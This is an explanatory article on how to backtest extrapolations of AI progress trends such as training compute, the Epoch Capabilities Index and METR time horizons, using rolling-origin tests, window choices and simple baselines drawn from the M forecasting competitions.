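# Pseudo-out-of-sample and rolling-origin testing of AI trend extrapolations

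## What it means to test a trend on data it has not seen

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to forecast future ones. People who study AI progress often do this with the computing power that developers use for training, AI systems' exam scores, and the length of the tasks those systems can finish. They extend these trends by months or years.

A trend line can fit past data very closely and still forecast badly. The forecaster chose the line because it fit those data, so the close fit is partly a result of that choice, and a curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any data closely. The line's error on data that were not used to fit it is a better measure of how well it forecasts. The standard way to measure this error is to hold out the latest data, fit the curve to the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-out data.

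Suppose somebody records the world's best score on a made-up index every six months. On 31 July 2023, a forecaster has six scores and fits a straight line to them by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared errors.

| Date | Score | Line through the first six scores | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| July 2021 | 12 | 12.3 | −0.3 |
| January 2022 | 15 | 14.8 | 0.2 |
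| July 2022 | 17 | 17.2 | −0.2 |
| January 2023 | 20 | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| July 2023 | 22 | 22.1 | −0.1 |
| January 2024 | 28 | 24.6 | 3.4 |
| July 2024 | 33 | 27.1 | 5.9 |

The forecast origin is 31 July 2023, the date on which the forecaster makes the forecast or pretends to make it. The forecaster may fit the trend only to earlier data. The two scores from 2024 are the hold-out data, used only to evaluate the forecast. The forecast horizon is the time from the origin to the target date, which is about six months for the first score and about twelve for the second.

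In-sample fit is how close the line comes to the points used to fit it. Here, no miss exceeds about 0.3, and the line accounts for 99.7% of the variance in the six scores. On the hold-out data, the misses are more than ten times as large. Someone who waited for all eight scores and fitted one line to them would not notice the problem. That line passes within 2.4 points of every score and accounts for 96% of the variance, which most people would call a good fit. But the last two scores were used to fit this line, so its largest miss is less than half the error that a forecaster in July 2023 would have made.

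Suppose the forecaster published the line in August 2023, before anybody knew the 2024 scores. Comparing the line with those scores is then a genuine forecast test. If the forecaster instead had all eight scores in 2025, set aside the last two and fitted the line to the others, the comparison is a pseudo-out-of-sample test, also known as a backtest. The arithmetic is the same, but the forecaster in 2025 already knows the later scores, and someone who has seen progress speed up may choose the index, the curve or the origin accordingly.

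The great advantage of a backtest is that nobody has to wait for new data. It is also easy to repeat from a series of earlier origins, as in a rolling-origin test. Genuine tests, which must wait for new data, are scarcer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

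The word "pseudo" comes from econometrics. Economists who forecast inflation or output have a similar shortage of fresh data, since a quarterly series grows by four points a year, and they had long used "out-of-sample" loosely for any test on held-back observations. The American econometricians James Stock and Mark Watson chose more careful terms. Their 1999 paper *Forecasting Inflation* used the phrase "simulated out of sample", and by 2003, in a survey of asset prices as predictors of output and inflation, they were writing "pseudo out-of-sample". The prefix acknowledges that the economist has already seen the data, even though the equation was fitted without them. Their textbook introduced the term to many students.

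### What one point in an AI series is

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In a training compute trend, each point is one model, placed at its release date. The main public database belongs to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Some developers report their models' training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to estimate it. The first is to count operations. For the usual kind of language model, compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) × training examples × passes over the data. The second is to multiply the chip time used by the speed at which the chips ran. For example, ImageGPT, an image generator from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. If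 the chips ran at 30% of that peak, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI grades its entries by 90% confidence interval, with a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Estimates for closed commercial systems can get low grades. For example, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, based on guesses about smaller models in the same family, and grades the estimate "Speculative".

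The number of points in the series depends on how the frontier is defined. A strict definition includes only AI models that set a new record on release, which leaves very few for compute. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI names GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as the record-setters between May 2020 and December 2023. Epoch AI prefers a looser definition, which includes every AI model that ranked in the top ten by compute when it came out, because outliers affect it less. This yields at least twenty points from 2010 to 2024, enough for Epoch AI to look for changes in slope with ten points on either side.

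A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and each data point is the share that an AI model gets right. This is a more direct measurement than for compute, but scores are limited at both ends. Random guessing averages 25% on a four-option test, and errors in the answer key can put 100% out of reach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, or about 35 scores per benchmark, and only some of those can have been records. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark is useful for one to three years before scores bunch up near the top. At the recent pace of a new record about every two months, a single benchmark supplies roughly six to eighteen record scores in that time.

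Aggregate measures try to escape this short life by combining many tasks or many benchmarks. Two of them dominate the literature.

The METR time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with 50% (or 80%) probability. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current version uses 228 tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, though for 29% of the tasks METR had to fall back on an expert's value. The AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits the curve

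ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, so log₂ t = α/β. For GPT-4 it is about 4 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and warns that the number describes the difficulty of the tasks and has nothing to do with how long the AI works on them. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis covers 26 AI models, up to May 2026. The strict frontier series can have no more points than that.

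The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale, using scores from 41 benchmarks in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and s the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and s together from the table of scores, leaving out any AI model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI pins Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the data of September 2026, Epoch AI has 13 record-setters among reasoning models (AI models that work through a problem at length before answering) and 10 among the older, non-reasoning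 kind. That is the entire frontier series since March 2023.

### Three curves

The simplest trend is linear, y = a + bt, which adds the same amount b every unit of time. Epoch AI fits a linear trend to ECI scores and gets a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models.

An exponential trend, y = A·e^(kt), multiplies by the same factor in every unit of time. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln A + kt, a straight line with slope k, so a forecaster can plot the data on a log scale and fit a line as before. The doubling time T follows from e^(kT) = 2:

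T = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k

If the slope is in powers of ten per year, the doubling time T is 0.301 divided by the slope. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the growth of training compute for frontier language models as 5× a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Here k = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, so compute doubles every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. METR's original estimate, a doubling about every seven months, is roughly 3.3× a year. Doubling times can make disagreements look smaller than they are. Growth of 4× a year means a doubling every 6 months, which seems close to 5.2, but after five years the 4× and 5× forecasts differ by a factor of three.

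A logistic trend starts like an exponential and flattens out at a ceiling L:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the midpoint, the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. A logistic curve is the natural shape for a benchmark score, which cannot pass 100%. The ECI formula also implies a logistic curve for the expected score on any one benchmark if capability C rises in a straight line over time. Going from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, takes about 13 ECI points, or about eleven months at 14 points a year. On WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test with a gentler slope, it takes about 35 points, or about two and a half years.

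Early on, a logistic curve is nearly impossible to distinguish from an exponential. Well before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to L·e^(k(t − t₀)), an exponential with rate k. The logistic curve lies below this exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower. At the midpoint it is lower by a factor of two, which for a single estimate of training compute is still within the error band of Epoch AI's best grade.

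A second difficulty is that the early part of the curve depends on the ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ only through the combination L·e^(−kt₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later barely changes the early curve. With a seven-month doubling time, a ceiling ten times higher can be offset by a midpoint only 23 months later. A forecaster with only early data can therefore estimate the growth rate fairly well but have almost no idea where growth stops.

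Researchers disagree about whether METR time horizons follow an exponential or a logistic curve. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's data to locate the point where growth starts to slow. METR rejects the logistic curve, arguing that its data show no sign of a slowdown and that small changes in such data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. The paper's fit is in-sample because the dataset is so small, according to one of its footnotes. A close in-sample fit cannot settle the disagreement, because an exponential and a logistic curve with a distant ceiling can both fit the same data closely.

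### Why these series are hard to test

The shortage of points is a problem for both the fit and the test, because every score a tester holds out is one fewer to fit. If a tester holds out the last four of the 13 reasoning models on the ECI frontier, the trend is fitted to nine points and tested on four. Estimates of a change in pace tend to rest on even fewer points. METR suggested in its original paper that progress might have sped up in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate was based on six data points.

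The points also arrive at irregular intervals. In the ECI series, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are sixteen days apart, while almost a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4. A six-month forecast horizon starting in April 2023 contains no new records, while one starting in October 2025 contains five. An average over records therefore gives much more weight to periods when records were frequent.

Measurement error affects the hold-out data as well as the data used to fit the trend. Claude Fable 5 took the ECI record in June 2026 by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval more than six points wide. Part of any miss is therefore noise in the measured outcome, and even a forecaster who knew the true trend would miss. Including only record-setting models makes this worse, because an AI model whose error raises its score is more likely to enter the series than one whose error lowers it. Later revisions can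 also change the scores.

Aggregate measures also have ceilings, though they are less visible than a benchmark's 100%. METR (2026) acknowledges that even its enlarged suite has relatively few tasks that the latest AI models fail, and it now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the trend flattens there, the cause could be a shortage of hard tasks rather than a slowdown in AI. The scale may also be uneven lower down. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps have the same length on METR's log scale.

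Finally, the series are not independent. The same AI models appear in all of them, and a new training technique can lift several measures in the same month. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the logarithm of METR time horizons closely, with an R² of 0.85. Some of the overlap comes from how the data were estimated. Epoch AI lacked better information on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it inferred the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI tells users to drop such entries when they study how compute relates to benchmarks, and the same caution applies to backtests. A forecasting method that succeeds on compute, the ECI and METR time horizons has therefore passed something closer to one test than three.

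## How a rolling-origin test is run

A forecaster who splits a series once gets a single miss for each target date, and its size depends partly on where the split happened to fall. A rolling-origin test repeats the split at one date after another, which shows how much the misses vary. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, trace descriptions of the method back to 1972. Other writers call it "time series cross-validation" or "prequential evaluation". It runs as follows:

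1. Choose the forecasting method, the forecast horizons h (say, six and twelve months) and the smallest training set worth fitting.
2. Place the first origin T at the earliest date by which that many observations exist.
3. Set aside everything dated after T and fit the curve to the rest.
4. Forecast the value at T + h for each horizon h.
5. Record the error, e(T, h) = observed value at T + h − forecast.
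6. Move the origin forward, by a fixed step or to the next release, and return to step 3.
7. Stop when T + h passes the end of the data, and average the errors for each horizon separately.

A line fits any two points perfectly, however noisy they are, so the smallest training set should have more than two. But each additional point required leaves one fewer origin to test from. A three-month test is weak evidence about a two-year forecast, so the test horizon should match the one that matters in use, as *Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends.

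### Two origins, worked by hand

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, as of 1 September 2026, is small enough to test with a calculator. Take 7 August 2025 as the origin. Six reasoning models had set records by then: o1-mini (136.64), o1 (142.67), Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.63), o3 (147.06), o3-pro (147.51) and GPT-5 (150.00). They came out 0, 96, 200, 216, 271 and 329 days after 12 September 2024. The mean day is 185.3 and the mean score 144.75, and least squares gives the slope

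b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)² = 2,748.6 / 71,463 = 0.03846 points a day

or 14.05 points a year. Claude Fable 5 set a record on 9 June 2026, which is day 635. The line's forecast for that date is 144.75 + 0.03846 × (635 − 185.3) = 162.05. The naive forecast repeats GPT-5's 150.00. The drift forecast continues from GPT-5 at the average rate since o1-mini, 13.36 points in 329 days, and reaches 162.43 after another 306 days.

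With the origin moved back to 20 June 2024, the records are GPT-4 (126.19, day 0), Claude 3 Opus (126.51, day 352), GPT-4 Turbo (127.61, day 392), GPT-4o (128.80, day 426) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00, day 464), with days counted from 14 March 2023. The slope is 882.3 / 140,349 = 0.00629 points a day, or 2.30 a year. The target this time is the release of GPT-5, on day 877.

| | From 20 June 2024 to 7 August 2025 | Miss | From 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026 | Miss |
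|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 150.00 | | 162.48 | |
| Line | 131.28 | 18.72 | 162.05 | 0.43 |
| Drift | 133.39 | 16.61 | 162.43 | 0.05 |
| Naive | 130.00 | 20.00 | 150.00 | 12.48 |

A tester who tried only the August 2025 origin would report that a straight line predicts AI capability ten months ahead to within half a point, well inside the measurement error. Using only the June 2024 origin, the same tester would report a miss of almost 19 points, barely better than assuming no progress. Both columns use the same method. The results differ because o1-mini came out twelve weeks after the June 2024 origin, with a score that the line did not reach until December 2027.

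The comparison is not quite fair, because the horizon is 413 days from June 2024 and 306 days from August 2025. This difference hardly matters, since the June 2024 line is already 16.5 points too low after 306 days. A more serious objection is that the August 2025 fit begins at o1-mini, where Epoch AI splits the series, and nobody in June 2024 could have known there would be a split there.

### The design choices

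Until 2000, forecasters made most of these choices without discussing them. Tashman complained in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000) that this made accuracy studies hard to replicate or compare, and reviewed the options. For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling the origin, re-estimating the coefficients at each origin and using more than one test period.

A fixed origin lets the organiser of a forecasting competition keep the hold-out data secret, so nothing leaks into the fit. But it gives only one forecast per horizon for each series, and Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, points out that an outlier or a sudden change of level can then make a poor method beat a better one. The ECI has a sudden change of level in September 2024.

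The next choice is the window, which is the set of past records used to fit each forecast. Joining Epoch AI's two sets of records gives one frontier of 18 AI models, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The table below uses each record from the fifth onward as an origin if the data extend at least 306 days beyond it. The expanding window uses every record from GPT-4 up to the origin, and the sliding window uses the latest five. A positive miss means the forecast was too low.

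| Origin | Target date | Best score by then | Line, expanding | Line, sliding | Drift since GPT-4 | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | 22 April 2025 | 147.1 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| 12 September 2024 | 15 July 2025 | 147.5 | 11.4 | −3.9 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| 17 December 2024 | 19 October 2025 | 150.3 | 6.5 | −11.2 | −0.2 | 7.6 |
| 31 March 2025 | 31 January 2026 | 155.1 | 5.3 | −7.4 | 2.9 | 10.4 |
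| 16 April 2025 | 16 February 2026 | 156.2 | 3.4 | −6.8 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 10 June 2025 | 12 April 2026 | 158.6 | 2.9 | −1.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| 7 August 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| 7 October 2025 | 9 August 2026 | 162.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| Average size of miss | | | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 11.4 |

The expanding line is too low every time because its fit always includes the slow months of 2023 and early 2024. The sliding line drops those months, but its fit then extends the jump to o1 as if it were the normal pace. In December 2024 its slope is almost 23 points a year, which gives a forecast of 161.5 for October 2025, when the actual record was 150.3. The two windows do equally badly on average, and which one looks better at a given origin is close to random. Whether fitting a trend helps at all also depends on the origin, since the naive forecast made from September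 2024 beats the expanding line.

The literature tends to favour expanding windows for series this short. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that most practitioners prefer them when data are scarce. Hewamalage and colleagues agree, though they also allow a compromise in which the window grows to a set length and then slides. *Greykite* instead recommends testing with whichever window the forecaster will use in practice. This seems right, since the test is meant to show how that forecaster will perform.

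As the origin moves, Tashman distinguishes recalibrating the model, which means re-estimating its coefficients, from updating it, which means keeping the old coefficients and feeding in new observations. People who forecast with large machine-learning systems often only update, because retraining is expensive. For a trend line, updating could mean keeping the June 2024 slope of 2.30 points a year and restarting the line from GPT-5's score in August 2025. This gives a forecast of 151.9 for June 2026, which is more than ten points too low. Refitting a line to a dozen points takes almost no computation, so there is no reason to skip it.

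Several origins can all test the same growth conditions. The last five origins in the table, from March to October 2025, fall in one stretch of steady growth. The expanding line misses by an average of 3.5 points at those origins, compared with 11.5 at the three earlier ones. In economics, the equivalent precaution is to test in both booms and recessions. The ECI's growth has changed pace once since 2023, so a tester can include or exclude that change but cannot use this series to estimate how often such changes occur.

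### Irregular release dates

Textbook procedures are mostly designed for monthly or quarterly data. Developers release AI models at irregular intervals, so the tester has to decide what counts as a forecast to be scored.

A test can score each release, comparing the forecast with every new record on the day it appears, or score each day, comparing the forecast with the best score available that day. The line through the first six reasoning models misses the seven later records set by 9 June 2026 by 1.0 point on average. If the same line is scored on each of those 306 days, the average miss is 1.4 points, and the line is too high on about six days in seven. The best available score stays flat until a model beats it, while the line keeps rising, so the line is close to the best score when a record is set and usually above it between records.

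Scoring by release also helps the forecaster somewhat, because it assumes that a record arrives on the date being scored. By 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's table had no successor to Claude Fable 5 as record holder. The trend line had meanwhile climbed to 165.3, so a forecast that was 0.4 points too low on 9 June was 2.8 points too high twelve weeks later. Scoring by release is suited to testing forecasts of how good the next record will be when it comes, which is also what Epoch AI's published prediction intervals describe. Scoring by day is the better test of forecasts of what the best AI model will score on a given date.

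The same choice arises for the origins. In the table, the origins of 31 March and 16 April 2025 are nearly the same test. Origins at the end of each quarter would spread the weight evenly over time, but they would produce an exact duplicate whenever a quarter passed without a new record, because the fitted line could not change.

At each origin the tester must also rebuild the frontier by going through the AI models released by then in date order and keeping those that beat all their predecessors. If scores never changed, the tester could just cut today's list off at the origin date, since a later release cannot undo an earlier record. The frontier also depends on which categories of model are included. The last five of Epoch AI's non-reasoning record-setters came out after o1-mini and were never the best AI model overall, so they belong in a test of the non-reasoning series but not in the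 joint frontier.

Small revisions can also alter the list. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.32 points, so a slightly different estimate would remove it from the list. Scores also usually arrive some time after a model's release, so a forecaster on GPT-5's launch day would not yet have had its score of 150. Hewamalage and colleagues class the use of such late information as data leakage, along with smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it. The ECI can also have leakage because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so later AI models can affect the scores of earlier ones.

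### Why not leave out random points?

The standard test in most of machine learning is k-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles the data, divides them into k equal groups, fits the model to all but one group, predicts that group, and repeats until every group has been predicted. When each group contains one observation, this is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Every point is used for both fitting and testing, which is attractive when there are only 18 points.

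Leaving out a single record lets the trend fit use records from after the one it predicts. Suppose a tester in August 2025 leaves out only o1, released in December 2024, and fits a line to the other ten records. The line puts o1 at 140.0, which is 2.7 points too low. A line through the five records known in June 2024 puts it at 129.8, which is 12.9 points too low. The first estimate is an interpolation between o1-mini and GPT-5, which a forecaster could not make because the later record would not exist yet.

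Shuffling does less harm when the forecasting method is an autoregression, which predicts the next value from the previous few, so each row of its data holds a short run of past values and the value that followed. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive methods whose errors are uncorrelated. In their simulations, it estimated forecast error more accurately than holding out the end of the series did. If the errors are correlated, the method has missed some pattern in the data, and cross-validation will underestimate its error.

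Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes even this. Write μᵢ for the true expected value of observation i, εᵢ for its random error and μ̃ᵢ for the prediction from a fit that leaves i out. The expected squared error in leave-one-out cross-validation is then

σ² + average E(μᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)² − 2 × average E(μ̃ᵢ εᵢ)

where σ² is the variance of the random errors. A tester wants the middle term, which measures how close the method comes to the truth. For independent data the last term is zero. In a time series it generally is not, because εᵢ is part of observation i, which then serves as a predictor for observation i + 1, and that row is still in the training set. The bias fades as the series grows, and Lusompa does not estimate how large it is in a short one. It does vanish for the final observation, which has no later rows to contaminate. A rolling-origin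 test that forecasts one step ahead only ever tests observations in that position.

In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared eleven ways of estimating forecast error on 62 real series, such as river flows, share prices and electricity demand. They hid the last 30% of each series, estimated the error from the first 70%, and compared the estimates with the error on the hidden part. Ordinary cross-validation gave the best estimates on the 31 stationary series, whose mean and variance stay constant over time. On the 31 non-stationary series it was among the worst, and the best estimates came from hold-outs that kept the order of time, either a single one or several at random origins. Cross-validation also tended to underestimate the error, while the time-ordered tests tended to overestimate it.

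Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, found much the same in simulations where the data-generating process slowly changed. Even fairly small changes often gave cross-validation the largest bias and variance. On S&P 500 share prices, the gap between cross-validation and time-ordered tests was around 10% of the estimated error.

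It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI trends. The shortest real series that Cerqueira and colleagues used has 949 points, and they forecast only one step ahead. But the conditions that Bergmeir and colleagues set do not hold for AI trends, because an AI frontier series is far from stationary and a line fitted to dates is not an autoregression. The case for keeping the data in time order is therefore strong, even though doing so leaves very few origins.

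### Holding out tasks instead of dates

Some of the best-known cross-validation in this field tests how well a curve predicts held-out attempts at tasks, rather than future results. In 2026, METR compared about a dozen curves relating a task's length to an AI model's chance of completing it. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI model and family, METR refitted the curve without that model's attempts at the family, then predicted those attempts. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because a near-copy of the missing task could remain in the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model predicted best.

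Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar test, dividing 79 families into five groups. Their two more flexible curves, which let difficulty rise unevenly with task length, beat METR's common-steepness curve on all twelve measures.

These tests check whether a measured time horizon correctly predicts success on tasks that the AI model has not yet tried. Leaving out random task families is sound for this, since the tasks have no order in time. But neither the fit nor the score uses release dates. Shuffling the release dates in Nguyen and Fithian's data would destroy the trend but leave every cross-validation score unchanged. A forecast test on these data has to hold out the latest AI models and predict their time horizons from those of earlier models.

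The measurement still matters for extrapolation because it determines the data points used to fit the trend. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that reasonable choices of curve changed the 50% time horizon by a factor of about 1.5. If time horizons double every seven months, that difference equals about four months of progress. It also affects one of the latest points in the series, where a change has the most influence on the slope.

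## Simple forecasts as the standard to beat: the M competitions

The line through all past ECI records missed by 6.5 points on average over the eight origins tested above, which means little without a comparison. The naive forecast missed by 11.4 points and drift by 4.4, so a tester who compares the line with only one of them can make it look like a success or a failure.

Forecasting researchers have spent decades working out which simple forecasts a new method should have to beat. Much of their evidence comes from the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s. Entrants forecast the withheld final values of many real time series, and the organisers compare the entries with simple methods.

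### The baselines

The T observations, y(1) to y(T), are equally spaced, and the forecast is for h steps after the last one. The example column uses the made-up index from earlier, with half-yearly scores of 10, 12, 15, 17, 20 and 22, to forecast the score two steps ahead. The actual score was 33.

| Method | Forecast for h steps ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | y(T) | 22.0 |
| Drift | y(T) + h × [y(T) − y(1)] / (T − 1) | 26.8 |
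| Single exponential smoothing | ℓ(T) | 19.8 |
| Holt's linear trend | ℓ(T) + h × b(T) | 27.0 |
| Damped trend | ℓ(T) + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × b(T) | 25.4 |
| Theta | ½ × [L(T + h) + S] | 23.4 |
| Simple average | mean of single smoothing, Holt and damped trend | 24.1 |

Single exponential smoothing keeps a running level,

ℓ(t) = α y(t) + (1 − α) ℓ(t − 1)

where α lies between 0 and 1, so older observations count for less and less. With α = 1 it is the naive forecast. On a rising series the level lags behind, which is why the forecast of 19.8 is below the latest score. Holt's method adds a running trend b:

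ℓ(t) = α y(t) + (1 − α) [ℓ(t − 1) + b(t − 1)]

b(t) = β [ℓ(t) − ℓ(t − 1)] + (1 − β) b(t − 1)

The damped trend method multiplies b(t − 1) by φ, a number slightly below 1, wherever it appears in these equations. Each further step then adds less than the one before. The total rise stays below φ / (1 − φ) times the current trend, however distant the target date. With φ = 0.9, this limit equals nine steps of growth at the current trend.

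Theta starts from a least-squares line, L(t). The forecaster builds a second series, 2y(t) − L(t), in which every observation lies twice as far from the line, and smooths it to get a flat forecast, S. Theta is the average of L and S. Because S is flat, the Theta forecast has half the slope of the line, so it is another way of discounting a trend. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), a replication of M4, describes the simple average in the last row as one of that competition's benchmarks.

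The example uses α = β = 0.5 and φ = 0.9. In practice, software picks the values that would have minimized the squared one-step-ahead errors. Monthly and quarterly series usually need seasonal adjustment first, but AI series do not.

### Simple methods hold their own, 1979 to 2000

*Accuracy of Forecasting* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1979) compared methods on 111 time series. Single exponential smoothing beat the Box–Jenkins approach, which many statisticians had expected to win. In Box–Jenkins, an analyst studies each series and chooses an ARIMA equation, which predicts the next value from earlier values and earlier errors. Averages of several methods also beat the individual methods they combined. Makridakis and Hibon presented the paper at the Royal Statistical Society, where it was poorly received. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* quotes one discussant who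 suspected that the two lacked skill with Box–Jenkins.

They answered with a larger study in which experts ran their own methods. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports the results of this first M competition, now known as M1. It used 1,001 series from business, economics and demography, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. Forecasts extended up to six years ahead for the yearly series, eight quarters for the quarterly and 18 months for the monthly. The Box–Jenkins method took an expert more than an hour per series, so the expert who ran it forecast only 111 of them.

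Single exponential smoothing with a seasonal adjustment had the lowest average percentage error overall, but the margins were small. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) reran several methods on the same data and found average errors of 17.0% for smoothing, 17.7% for the seasonally adjusted naive forecast and 18.9% for a modern automatic ARIMA.

The results were different for the yearly series, which are the closest to AI data. Single smoothing did badly on them, and its errors grew with the forecast horizon because it ignores the trend. Holt's method was among the best, but the organisers suspected that some of the sophisticated methods lost accuracy by extending trends too far. A simple average of six methods beat each of the six, and also beat an average weighted by past errors. A preliminary check found no sign that methods did relatively better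 on longer series, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting from only a dozen points.

M3, whose results came out in 2000, had 3,003 series, 645 of them yearly, with the same forecast horizons for yearly, quarterly and monthly data. The Theta method won. In the 2020 rerun, its symmetric percentage error, which treats forecast and outcome alike, was 13.1%, against 15.8% for the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. On the yearly series, *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) gives 16.8% for Theta, 17.8% for single smoothing and 18.8% for ARIMA. Theta's inventors had described it in such a complicated way that its win looked like a victory for sophisticated methods, but in 2003 Hyndman and a colleague showed how simple it was.

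Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. The same was true in 51 of the 62 comparisons that involved extrapolation. In the 25 papers that quantified the difference, complexity raised the error by 27% on average.

These figures deserve some suspicion. Green and Armstrong count a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, and they did the rating themselves. They classify damped trends, combinations of forecasts and even an expert system called Rule-Based Forecasting as simple. They describe their estimate as crude and invite others to redo it. The advantage they report for simple methods also shrinks across the competitions. Simple methods had 34% less error than complex ones in M1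 and 27% less in M2, a small contest in which some entrants had background information about the series. In M3 the difference was under 1%. Green and Armstrong think that entrants had learnt from the earlier defeats and stopped submitting the worst complex methods. That is plausible, but if so, the 27% average partly reflects methods that few people would now use.

### What changed with M4

M4, held in 2018, had 100,000 series: 23,000 yearly, 24,000 quarterly, 48,000 monthly, and the rest weekly, daily or hourly. Slawek Smyl, then a data scientist at Uber, won with a mix of exponential smoothing and a neural network, described in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020). His entry's percentage error was almost 10% lower than that of the simple average of three smoothing methods, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their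 far reaching contributions*. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, mostly of statistical methods.

For the yearly series, *FFORMPP* (2019) gives errors as multiples of each series' average past change from one year to the next:

| Entry | Yearly series | All series |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 2.98 | 1.53 |
| Second | 3.06 | 1.54 |
| Third | 3.13 | 1.54 |
| Theta | 3.37 | 1.69 |

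The winner's average error over the six years was about three times a typical year's change, and about 12% smaller than Theta's. Theta had a percentage error of 14.6% on these series in the Monash comparison, against 16.4% for single smoothing, which ignores the trend. So using half of the trend cut the error by about 11%, and the winner cut it by roughly the same proportion again.

Most of the pure machine-learning entries in M4 lost to the seasonally adjusted naive forecast, so the competition did not show that machine learning beats simple methods in general. Makridakis and colleagues suggest in their 2020 review that a few hundred observations are too few for methods with so many parameters. The second-placed entry used machine learning only to choose weights for a combination of standard methods. On the M1 data, its average error was 15.9%, compared with 17.0% for the 1982 winner, an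 improvement of about one percentage point in almost four decades.

Training one method on many short series at once gets around the lack of data in each. Entrants in M5, held in 2020, forecast 28 days of unit sales for 42,840 series from ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. The series ranged from single products in single stores to the total for all ten. The winning entry averaged several sets of gradient-boosted decision trees, each trained across many products. Its error was about 22% below that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. This complex method won on thousands of related series that shared a calendar and promotions.

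Training across series does not always help. In the Monash comparison, a linear regression fitted to all the series in a dataset together matched Theta on M4's yearly series (14.5% error against 14.6%), but on 518 yearly tourism series its error was 46.9% against Theta's 32.0%. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) reports that few methods beat the naive forecast on those tourism data.

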